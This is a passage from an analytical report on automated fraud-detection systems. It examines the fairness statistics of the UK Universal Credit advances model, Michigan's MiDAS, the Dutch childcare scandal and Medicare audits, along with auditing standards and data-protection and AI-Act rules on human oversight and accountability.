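The department argues that its controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud than the model has caught directly. Fraudsters who expect a check may not apply, and a count of rejected requests would not include them. The department estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. However, these ranges overlap, so losses could have risen, and the model is only one of several controls introduced after the early frauds.

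A better argument for the model is that the alternatives are worse. The appointments it helped to replace put every honest claimant through a check. Checking nobody would risk repeating the early losses, and checking people at random would find fewer frauds for the same effort. The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that caseworkers refused requests the model rated high-risk 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample.

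That comparison needs some care. The assessment describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If $h$ is the refusal rate for high-risk requests and $l$ the rate for low-risk ones, a plain half-and-half sample would give

$$\frac{h}{(h+l)/2} = \frac{2h}{h+l} \le 2$$

so a ratio of 2.9 would be impossible. Presumably the department either reweighted the sample to resemble all requests or drew the same fraction from each group.

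A ratio also doesn't show how often a flag is wrong, which is what a claimant would most want to know. If caseworkers refused 7.5 percent of a representative sample, which corresponds to the top of the official range (£60 million out of £0.8 billion), they would refuse about 22 percent of flagged requests. With 7,000 refusals in three years, the model would have flagged about 32,000 requests, and the department would have paid 25,000 of those after a check. If caseworkers refused only 2 percent of the sample, they would refuse about 6 percent of flagged requests, and more than 110,000 claimants would have waited for an advance that the department then approved.

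The department could replace these guesses by publishing the refusal rates it already uses for the comparison. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of the same letter on the website Beyond the Vote, quotes the department's then head as saying it has no formal random programme for measuring the exact share of fraudulent requests.

The wait seems to be short for most people. The median claimant whose flagged request was approved got the money within a day of asking, while the median claimant with no flag was paid the same day. These medians don't show how long the longest waits were, and claimants who can't quickly find a missing document are likely to be among those who waited longest.

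The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts benefit fraud at £6.8 billion in 2025–26, which is enough to justify a serious effort against it. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7 to 8.5 percent of spending in a year, mostly because of less fraud over earnings, which the advances model does not check. The same report estimates that claimants were underpaid by £1.2 billion because of officials' mistakes and missed another £3.7 billion because of their own, and a model trained to find fraudulent requests will not detect either kind of underpayment.

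### Referral and refusal by group

The fairness assessment covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. For each group of claimants, the department calculated how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely a caseworker was to refuse it after a referral. It published only ratios between groups, so 1.67 in the table means that the model was 1.67 times as likely to refer a request from a claimant aged 16 to 24 as one from a claimant aged 35 to 44.

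| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
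| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is striking but unreliable. People of that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or when moving from an older benefit, and they made up 0.1 percent of the data.

If a refusal means that the request was fraudulent, the last column compares the model's precision between groups. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its flags for the older group were just over half as likely to be right. It may have learned to treat something common among older claimants as a warning sign when it usually isn't one. The department has accepted that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it.

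For non-UK nationals, the flags were right about as often as for UK nationals (the difference between 0.97 and 1 could be chance). This is some evidence that the model did not flag foreigners on weaker grounds. But equal precision can still leave honest people in one group with a much heavier burden. If the model refers a share $r$ of a group's requests with precision $p$, and a share $\pi$ of all the group's requests are fraudulent, then:

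$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{r\,(1-p)}{1-\pi}$$

If precision is the same for both groups and fraud is rare in both, the false positive rate rises almost in proportion to $r$. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of every 100,000 requests from UK nationals. Caseworkers refuse 20 percent of those, and the department pays the other 800 after checking them. For every 100,000 requests from non-UK nationals, the model would flag 2,270 and the department would pay about 1,830 after checking them. An honest non-UK claimant would be about 2.3 times as likely as an honest UK claimant to face a delay and a request for documents.

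Retraining may not remove this difference. If fraud really is more common among requests in one group, perhaps because fraudsters pose as members of it, a model can usually equalise precision or the false positive rate across groups, but not both. The department would have to decide which kind of inequality is worse.

The department judges a result "good" if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. This test is too easy to pass. Both ratios for couples are below 1, so the department considers the model to be working well for them. But the model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, while caseworkers were only about a quarter as likely to refuse them. The standard that shows a problem for people aged 55 to 65 shows a worse problem for couples.

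Lower precision for one group is a warning sign of unfair treatment but does not prove it. Suppose a model flags every request with at least a 10 percent chance of fraud, and its probabilities are accurate. In one group, all the flagged requests have a 12 percent chance. In another, half have a 12 percent chance and half, from an organised gang, have a 50 percent chance. Precision is 12 percent in the first group and 31 percent in the second, although the model applied the same cut-off to both. To distinguish this situation from unfair treatment, the department would need to compare refusal rates for requests with similar scores.

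Age is the only characteristic in the table that British equality law protects. Too few flagged claimants answered the department's optional questions for it to measure differences by ethnicity or disability, so nobody outside the department can rule out large differences. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, argues that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That seems too strong, because the department could confidentially survey flagged claimants or test the model on a sample whose characteristics it knows.

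In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in Britain, concludes, partly from classified information, that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, since a model can treat nationalities differently through other features that are more common among foreigners. The IMA also concludes that European citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage. That is harder to reconcile with the ratio, unless these citizens differ from other foreign claimants or an extra check doesn't count as a disadvantage.

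In the published figures, the advances model referred claimants who reported an illness about a third as often as others. This doesn't fit well with a critical research group's statement, reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, that earlier tools disproportionately flagged disabled claimants. However, an illness is not the same as a disability in law, and the group may have had other tools in mind.

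### Why a refusal doesn't prove that the flag was right

All of these comparisons depend on caseworkers' decisions, because the department counts a referral as correct whenever a caseworker refuses the advance. Some refusals will be mistakes, and caseworkers may wrongly refuse more non-UK nationals if honest claimants in that group find it harder to produce British documents. For example, caseworkers might refuse 20 of every 100 flagged requests from both UK and non-UK nationals. If all 20 from UK nationals were fraudulent, but 10 of the 20 from non-UK nationals were honest requests with missing papers, the model's flags would be right half as often for non-UK nationals despite the equal refusal rates.

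When a fraud model's precision is measured by the share of flagged requests that reviewers refuse, the measurement may be less accurate if reviewers know which requests were flagged, because their trust in the model can lead them to refuse more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged requests are fraudulent. A caseworker who doesn't know about the flags might refuse half of the fraudulent requests and 5 percent of the honest ones, 95 in all. One who knows about the flags and trusts the model might refuse 70 percent of the fraudulent requests and 15 percent of the honest ones, 205 in all. The model's measured precision would rise from 9.5 to 20.5 percent, although its true precision was 10 percent in both cases.

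The British department has taken sensible precautions against this by hiding the score, hiding the source of the referral and mixing in low-risk requests. Because caseworkers aren't told which requests are low-risk, the 2.9 ratio is more informative than most such figures. But caseworkers still know that each request was sent for a fraud check, and if few of the requests are low-risk, they can reasonably assume that most are suspicious. Hiding the score also doesn't correct mistakes that caseworkers would make anyway, such as misjudging a foreign tenancy agreement.

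Those mistakes can feed back into the model, as they can at a bank that trains a model on its analysts' decisions, so retraining alone may not fix the differences by age and nationality. The department also needs some outcomes from a more reliable source, such as a full second inquiry into a sample of requests.

The published ratios describe the model before the promised retraining. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department would set out the changes in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The department wrote to Parliament about that assessment on 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on its website in September.

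The Department for Work and Pensions is testing another model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to the research group in the IBTimes report, only 21 percent of these reviews find an error. The department replies that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion and that staff will always make the decisions. It has also begun requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings or has stayed abroad too long. The department's announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, opens with a warning to "benefits cheats" but states that such a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

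### Michigan's findings of fraud without a reviewer

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to determine automatically that people had committed fraud. MiDAS relied largely on fixed rules that compared what claimants and employers had reported, although critics often cite it as a failure of artificial intelligence.

One of those rules spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the other eight weeks. The rule assigns her $500 of pay for each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefit. Her employer's report and her claim are both accurate, but averaging her pay makes them seem to conflict.

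When MiDAS found a conflict, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked among other things whether she had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, or chose one of the wrong answers, the system could issue a finding of fraud without further inquiry. This treated silence as evidence of intent, though even a real discrepancy could not have established intent. The claimant had to repay the benefit with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest. Someone accused of fraudulently collecting $3,000 owed $15,000 before interest, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

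The agency later reviewed its findings of fraud and reversed most of them.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely reported error rate of 93 percent comes from the first review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made by itself. The figure is the share of those findings that were false alarms. It doesn't mean that MiDAS accused 93 percent of claimants or got 93 percent of claims wrong. The full review, completed in 2017, gives a better estimate of 85 percent for findings made by the computer alone, or about 70 percent for all 62,784 findings. A reversal means that the agency could not support its finding of fraud, and some people whose findings were reversed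 may still have received too much by mistake.

No one reviewed the 40,195 findings made by computer alone. Staff had some part in the other findings, but their review was poor, since the agency still had to reverse 44 percent of them. That rate was lower than for the computer-only findings, which suggests that staff stopped some mistakes, though the cases that reached them may have been different from the start. "Some staff involvement" can also mean very little, such as an employee confirming that a questionnaire went unanswered without finding out why.

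Michigan reasonably wanted to replace an old computer system and reduce unemployment fraud, which takes money from a fund that employers pay for. But the money an agency collects is a misleading measure of success when its accusations are unreliable, because the total includes penalties paid by innocent people. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

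### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority had staff review its flags, but it gave them little information and a severe rule to apply. It pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and checks the amount later. In 2013, after news reports that gangs had collected Dutch benefits in the names of people living in Bulgaria, politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud.

From that year, the authority used a risk model that learned from past applications staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Dutch model could raise a person's score directly for being foreign, whereas the British model, according to the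 IMA, does not use nationality.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who reviewed a high-scoring application received no information about why it had scored highly. Their position was almost the reverse of the British caseworkers'. They knew that the application had been rated high-risk, which could bias them, but lacked the reasons, which might have helped them test the suspicion. Officials could have objected if they had known that a score rested partly on nationality, but with only the score they had to search the whole file for a problem.

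Childcare claims often contained errors, since parents had to document their hours, their contract and every payment. When the authority found an error, it applied what became known as the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents pay €2,000. If the parents could prove only €1,700 of their payments, the authority could demand back the whole €10,000. An official who concluded that they had made an honest mistake would still reach the same result under that rule. Officials reviewed claims without enough information, and the policy overrode their judgment.

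The model's contribution to the harm is hard to measure. Many of the families who suffered most came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childminding agency, and officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents without examining each case. Those investigations began with people's suspicions and did not need a risk score. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined some families even if the authority had chosen them at random. The model helped decide which families faced the rule, and it was more likely to select foreign ones.

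In *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Parliament had passed strict legislation, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of it until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

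Some people inside the authority noticed that something was wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote a memo about a group of parents whose payments the authority had stopped. She concluded that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen had more information than the officials who received unexplained scores, but she had no power to change the outcome.

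### Unusual billing in American healthcare

Organisations that receive public money can also be flagged for being unusual. Auditors for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, use data analytics to look for hospitals and doctors with unusual bills. A clinic might stand out because it charges for long appointments twice as often as similar clinics. It may be inflating its bills or treating sicker patients.

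For *Data analytics (ab)use in healthcare fraud audits*, Koreff, Weisner and Sutton (2021) conducted 40 interviews, mainly with people in healthcare organisations that had been subject to these audits. Interviewees said that auditors treated deviation from the norm as fraud, and that organisations had to justify how they differed from other providers. The researchers argue that data analytics tools gave auditors more power in an already unequal relationship, and that organisations changed their behaviour to look more like their peers.

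Such changes can make the statistics misleading. If the clinic with sicker patients starts billing for shorter appointments to avoid another audit, its figures will move towards the average and the auditors may record an improvement. But the clinic is now either undercharging or giving its patients less time with a doctor. As more providers do this, the average also falls, so a clinic that still bills accurately for long appointments looks even more unusual the following year.

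The agency that runs Medicare reported that its Fraud Prevention System, which screens claims before payment, identified or prevented $820 million in improper payments in its first three years. That figure includes payments the agency identified as well as those it stopped, and it does not subtract the cost to honest providers of answering auditors' questions. Even so, losses on this scale take money away from patients, and auditors could not read every Medicare claim themselves.

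These audits included human review, but according to the interviewees, the reviewers began by assuming that the norm was correct. The study doesn't include the auditors' account. They might have described hours spent ruling out innocent explanations, or cases in which a provider's explanation of its unusual patients turned out to be false. People who have been audited also have reasons to remember the audit as unfair, and some of the organisations may have overcharged. The interviews are good evidence of how the audits felt to the people audited, but they can't show how many of the auditors' findings were wrong.

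## Who is accountable for a missed or mistaken flag

A missed or mistaken flag may harm someone who relied on the accounts or someone who was wrongly flagged. Auditing standards protect investors and lenders, while data-protection law and the European Union's AI Act protect individuals an organisation acts against. All of these rules hold people and organisations responsible rather than the software.

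### A false sale at number 412

Suppose the detector flags 1,045 entries in the machine-parts wholesaler's ledger and the audit team has time to check 100. Keller's false €480,000 sale ranks 412th, because a botched system migration produced hundreds of stranger-looking entries in the same month. The team clears its 100 entries, finds nothing elsewhere and gives a clean opinion. A year later it emerges that the sale never happened, and a bank that lent money relying on the accounts wants to know who is to blame.

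Under the IAASB's revised fraud standard, the wholesaler's managers and board are primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor promises only reasonable assurance, so even a properly conducted audit can miss a material fraud, though this doesn't excuse accepting unpersuasive evidence. Missing the sale therefore doesn't in itself breach the standard, but the team has to show that it had enough evidence about revenue without opening entry 412.

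The standard requires auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue. If a significant transaction appears unusual, they must also evaluate whether its business purpose, or lack of one, suggests fraud. The bank would argue that a large manual sale posted the day before the year end was obviously unusual. The team might reply that nobody had looked at the sale, so it hadn't appeared unusual to anyone. The requirement refers to the auditor's understanding of the company and doesn't mention a model's score. But auditors must also test entries from the end of the period, and a simple rule for large manual entries would have flagged this one. The team would struggle to explain why it had relied on the ranking alone.

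The IAASB's 2023 guidance on automated tools offers a legitimate way to shorten the list. When a tool returns unexpected results, the guidance calls the items outliers and allows the auditor to refine the test before deciding which ones suggest a misstatement. It mentions separating the months affected by a system change and testing them differently. The team could have matched the migration entries to the project's error log and cleared them as a group, which might have moved Keller's entry close to the top. However, the guidance doesn't allow auditors to adjust a tool merely to match last year's number of exceptions or to hide the effects of poor data.

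The team can't dismiss the unread entries just because each one is small. Auditors set a figure called performance materiality below the level at which a misstatement matters, to leave room for small misstatements that add up. Under the guidance, this figure still applies when a tool has processed every entry. If performance materiality is €350,000, 32 unread false sales of €15,000 each would together exceed it.

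This guidance was written for simpler tools and states that it may not suit more advanced technology. It generally assumes that the auditor first decides what a normal result would look like, whereas an isolation forest works without that expectation. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues* (2026) proposes changes to clarify what auditors should consider when they use technology.

### The American rule on identified items

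The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States, addresses flagged items more directly in *Release No. 2024-007* (2024), which amends its standards on "technology-assisted analysis". Under the amendments, when auditors test the details of an account and identify items for further investigation, they should determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. In PCAOB standards, "should" means that auditors must comply unless they achieve the same objective in another way.

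The amendments don't require auditors to investigate every item separately. For example, if hundreds of payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, the auditor may be able to test them as a group. Unrelated items may not be suitable for grouping.

Under the amendments, an auditor who selects specific items to test should also determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items in the account contain a material misstatement, and do more work if there is. In the wholesaler's case, lawyers could argue about whether the team "identified" entry 412 when the model flagged it, or would have identified it only by selecting it for review. Under either reading, the team must investigate the entry, perhaps as part of a group, or consider the risk in the items it left untested.

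Some firms asked the PCAOB whether a clean result from a test of every transaction would be enough evidence. The board declined to give a general answer. It gave the example of an auditor who matches every invoice to a shipment using the company's own records, and who may still need to examine purchase orders or payments that came from outside the company.

According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. If Keller posted the entry on 30 December 2026, and the wholesaler is listed in the United States and uses the calendar year as its financial year, the amendments would cover the audit. The revised international fraud standard would first apply to the wholesaler's 2027 accounts. Auditors of earlier accounts still can't ignore flags, because the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes the amendments as clarifying existing responsibilities,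 and the previous international standard already requires journal entry testing.

### What the audit file should show

An example in *AI in audit* (2025), published by Britain's FRC, closely resembles the wholesaler's audit. An imaginary firm runs an anomaly detector alongside a set of rules on a retailer's journal entries. The firm keeps the rules because the detector might miss entries that somebody consistently posts to an unusual account. It gives each test a weight and sets a threshold, and the audit team must follow up every entry that scores above it.

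This avoids a pile of unread flags, but somebody still has to decide how much the team will read. The firm's central staff now make much of that decision before seeing the client's ledger. In the example, the new tool usually selects no more entries than the old method, although the firm did not aim for this.

The team must also understand why the model considered each high-risk entry unusual. In the example, the model flags some entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description and time of posting. The amounts turn out to be correct, so the team checks unflagged entries with the same description and finds that those entries are wrongly described, although the transactions are genuine. An explanation can therefore help an auditor find a problem in entries the model did not flag. The experiments with fraud analysts did not test this use.

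The FRC defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, not its inner workings. It accepts approximate explanation methods such as SHAP. Firms should keep central records of how they built and tested a tool, when it is suitable, how it can be explained and how they train staff to avoid automation bias. The audit file should show which version of the tool the team used, why it was suitable, how they checked the input data and what they did with the results.

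If the team ran the tool several times, it can use its judgment about whether to document every run or only the last. Documenting only the last run keeps files short but could hide something important. For example, if an early run ranked Keller's entry 60th and the final run ranked it 412th, an inspector would want to know what the team had changed.

### Generative and agentic tools

FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers language models and agentic systems, which may include an anomaly detector as one component. It describes three risks to audit quality:

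- **Deficient output:** The tool produces something wrong or incomplete. For example, it might summarise the wholesaler's contract but leave out the customer's right to return the goods.
- **Misuse of output:** The output is sound, but the auditor misunderstands it. In the FRC's example, a tool checks contracts for leases and the auditor treats its answer as a summary of the whole contract.
- **Non-compliant methodology:** The firm's own procedures allow an audit that doesn't meet the standards, even if the tool works and staff follow instructions. A firm might, for instance, accept a model's verdict on every sale as sufficient evidence. The FRC points out that a tool may cover a whole population but provide less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing.

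The guidance groups the remedies into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review or oversight. Firms can adjust the balance between them, so a lighter human review may be enough if a tool has performed well in tests and staff know how to use it. The FRC allows a firm to tolerate more errors from a tool if using it makes the audit as a whole less likely to miss a misstatement. This is reasonable, but a firm can only judge whether a tool meets that condition if it knows how often the tool fails, and the 2025 certification review found no formal monitoring of tools' effects on audit quality.

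The guidance also outlines what a real human review involves. The reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise a bad output and may have to form an independent view first. In one example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes to check the summary.

Responsibility stays with the firm and its accountants, not with the tool or its supplier. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* confirms that the firm and the engagement partner "retain full responsibility for audit quality". ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* summarises a draft ethics statement from British and Irish accountancy bodies that takes the same position on individual accountants. The draft also warns that a firm may place too much trust in an AI system it helped design.

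The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) published a two-part practice aid in October 2026. One part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other covers auditors' own tools (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Under the guidance, the engagement partner should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. The AICPA has also proposed a new fraud standard, which would take effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028 (RSM, *AICPA issues exposure draft and IAASB issues new standard on fraud*).

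The legal force of these texts varies.

| Text | Status | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| IAASB's revised fraud standard | Binding where a country has adopted it | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
| PCAOB's amendments | Binding on audits under PCAOB standards | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| IAASB's guidance on automated tools | Advice | Current audits |
| FRC's guidance of June 2025 and March 2026 | Advice | Current audits |
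| AICPA's practice aid | Advice | Current audits |
| AICPA's proposed fraud standard | Proposal | Periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, if adopted |

A firm breaks no rule by ignoring advice, but in a dispute it might have to explain why it thought its own approach was adequate.

### A list of warnings that nobody pursued

If an auditor tests 100 entries at random and misses Keller's sale, nothing in the file marks that sale as different from the other entries. A detector leaves a list that includes entry 412, perhaps with "late hour" and "manual posting" as the reasons for its score. In hindsight, that listing looks like a warning the team ignored.

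The team knew much less at the time. In the earlier example with the same number of flags, only about 4 percent were correct, so entry 412 would have looked much like the hundreds of innocent entries around it. A court that considered only this entry would probably overestimate how obvious the fraud was.

The same arithmetic also counts against the team. If the 45 wrongful entries were spread evenly through the list, about 41 would be among the 945 flags that nobody read. Each unread flag was probably innocent, but an auditor who knew the detector's precision could not reasonably have believed that all of them were. The team would need to show that other work, such as confirming sales directly with customers, covered the risk. In practice the team probably wouldn't know the precision, which makes its decision to stop at 100 harder to either criticise or justify.

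A firm that worries about such lists would do better to record why the team stopped where it did and what evidence covered the remaining entries. It could instead shorten the lists by raising the cut-off, or use the detector only for planning, where auditors don't have to pursue every unusual item. Either change would make the file look better without making the audit more likely to find the fraud.

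Fear of liability may also discourage firms from using these tools at all. In the literature review *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation*, Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022) report that firms hesitate to use data analytics broadly because they expect it to increase their legal liability.

An experiment with jurors suggests that this fear may be exaggerated. In *The effects of the internal control opinion*, Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson (2021) compared auditors who used analytics to test every transaction with auditors who used statistical sampling. They also varied whether the auditor had given the client's internal controls a clean or an adverse opinion. When the opinion was clean, jurors judged auditors who used sampling more negligent than those who used analytics. Jurors regarded analytics as a sign of a better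 audit, although they didn't think it provided more assurance.

In one experiment, jurors blamed the auditor less and the investor more after an adverse opinion. *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023), a later summary of the experiment, adds that this happened whether or not the auditor had used analytics. Presumably jurors thought the opinion had warned the investor.

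The comparison between analytics and sampling doesn't show how jurors would react to a list with the missed fraud at number 412. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) came closer in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, which studied how auditors follow up the many exceptions that analytics can produce. They found that jurors assessed higher negligence when auditors used artificial intelligence, and linked this to algorithm aversion. Perhaps jurors approve of auditors who look at everything, but are less forgiving when a machine does some of the judging. Neither result is much evidence of how such claims would be decided in England, where judges hear them without a jury.

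There is no well-known enforcement case over machine-learning flags that an auditor left unexamined. The PCAOB reports that its oversight found auditors who broke its rules when evaluating items from technology-assisted analysis, but it cites staff inspection reports rather than enforcement cases. The FRC's recent cases on weak journal testing may include unexamined flags, although the published summary doesn't mention any. The lack of a prominent case is only slightly reassuring, since a regulator would have to learn of the fraud and then find the flag in a confidential file.

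### An innocent customer and Article 22

Suppose the café owner in the earlier money-laundering example really did earn the extra €48,000 at a festival. Her bank's model gives the deposits a high score, and the bank closes her account. She is a sole trader, so she can't pay her staff or her own rent.

In the European Union, the café owner's main protection against an automated decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing her account would probably have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of what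 such a law may cover. If the bank relies on consent or the contract, she can still give her side of the story, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

The bank might argue that an analyst approved the closure, so the decision wasn't solely automated. But European data-protection regulators' guidelines on the article require more than token involvement. The analyst must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so clicking "confirm" on a score would not be enough.

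The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If SCHUFA had won, the woman could have been left with no one to explain her score, because the lender wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

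The ruling concerned credit scores, but the same argument could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. Much would depend on how closely analysts follow the scores. If they close accounts after 95 of every 100 flags, the score seems to determine the outcome, whereas if they clear 90 of the 100, they are probably exercising judgment. High agreement might be justified if the detector were very accurate, but when most flagged activity is innocent, it is a sign that analysts aren't checking the flags.

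In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. But a fraud or money-laundering investigation may limit this right. If the bank has reported its suspicion to the authorities, it generally can't tell the café owner, so she may be unable to contest a mistake that one festival invoice would resolve.

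### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain has replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to automate significant decisions if they inform the person affected and allow her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

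The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

The Act creates a simplified legal basis for using personal data for certain purposes, including detecting and preventing crime. An organisation that relies on this basis can't make a significant decision solely by automated means. A British bank could use it to look for suspicious payments, but would need either a person's meaningful involvement or a different legal basis before closing the café owner's account.

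For public benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. When the model flags a request for a Universal Credit advance, the caseworker's refusal involves a human to some extent, but the automatic delay before it may not. That delay might count as a significant decision if it left someone with no other money waiting several weeks, but probably not if it lasted only a day.

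### Financial fraud and benefits under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The café owner's bank would therefore not normally have to meet the high-risk requirements for its fraud model.

Benefit claimants get more protection. The Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The exception for financial fraud is in the entry on creditworthiness, not the one on benefits, so a model that flags claims for an authority to stop or reclaim payments is probably high-risk. The exemption for systems that only prepare a case for a human decision doesn't apply if the system profiles individuals, as a claimant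 fraud model normally does.

The designers of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, recognise automation bias and override its output. The organisation using it must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Claimants harmed by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Dutch officials who received a score without reasons would have struggled to meet these oversight requirements.

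These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefits systems and the later one to AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, claimants have to rely mainly on data-protection law and national rules on official decisions.

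An audit firm's journal-entry detector isn't on the high-risk list. It could count as high-risk if an employer used it to monitor or evaluate staff, for instance by ranking bookkeepers on how many of their entries it flagged.

### Blame without time or information

The rules all depend on a responsible human, but the person named on a decision may have had little chance to get it right. Suppose a bank gives an analyst 90 alerts to close in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, or five minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can properly check at most 15 and must decide the rest mostly from the score. If one of those decisions ruins a customer, the record shows that she reviewed the alert and approved its closure, but it may not show that her manager set the target.

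In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the human nearest an automated system. That person can take the blame for a failure and so protect the organisation or the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He wants public bodies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

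Defenders of the present approach can reply that an audit firm would have less reason to check its tools if it could pass the blame to the software or its supplier. Suppose a firm could pay $c$ for better testing of its detector, which would reduce the chance of missing a fraud by $\Delta$. The fraud would cause a loss of $L$, and the firm would bear a share $s$ of it. Testing pays for the firm if:

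$$s \times \Delta \times L > c$$

If testing costs €200,000 and reduces the chance of missing a €10 million fraud from 5 to 2 percent, it saves €300,000 on average. A firm that bears the whole loss should pay for the test. If the firm and the supplier each bear half, each saves only €150,000, which is less than the test costs, so neither will pay for it alone. They could agree to share the cost, but they wouldn't need to if one of them bore the whole loss.

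The argument is a good reason to hold the firm responsible, but it gives little reason to blame a junior auditor or a bank analyst, who can't commission a test or hire more reviewers. Engagement partners have a level of responsibility between the two. They must make sure the team has enough time, so a partner who accepts a budget of 100 reviews for a list of 1,045 should have to defend that choice. But the partner may not have helped build the detector and may not know which frauds it misses.

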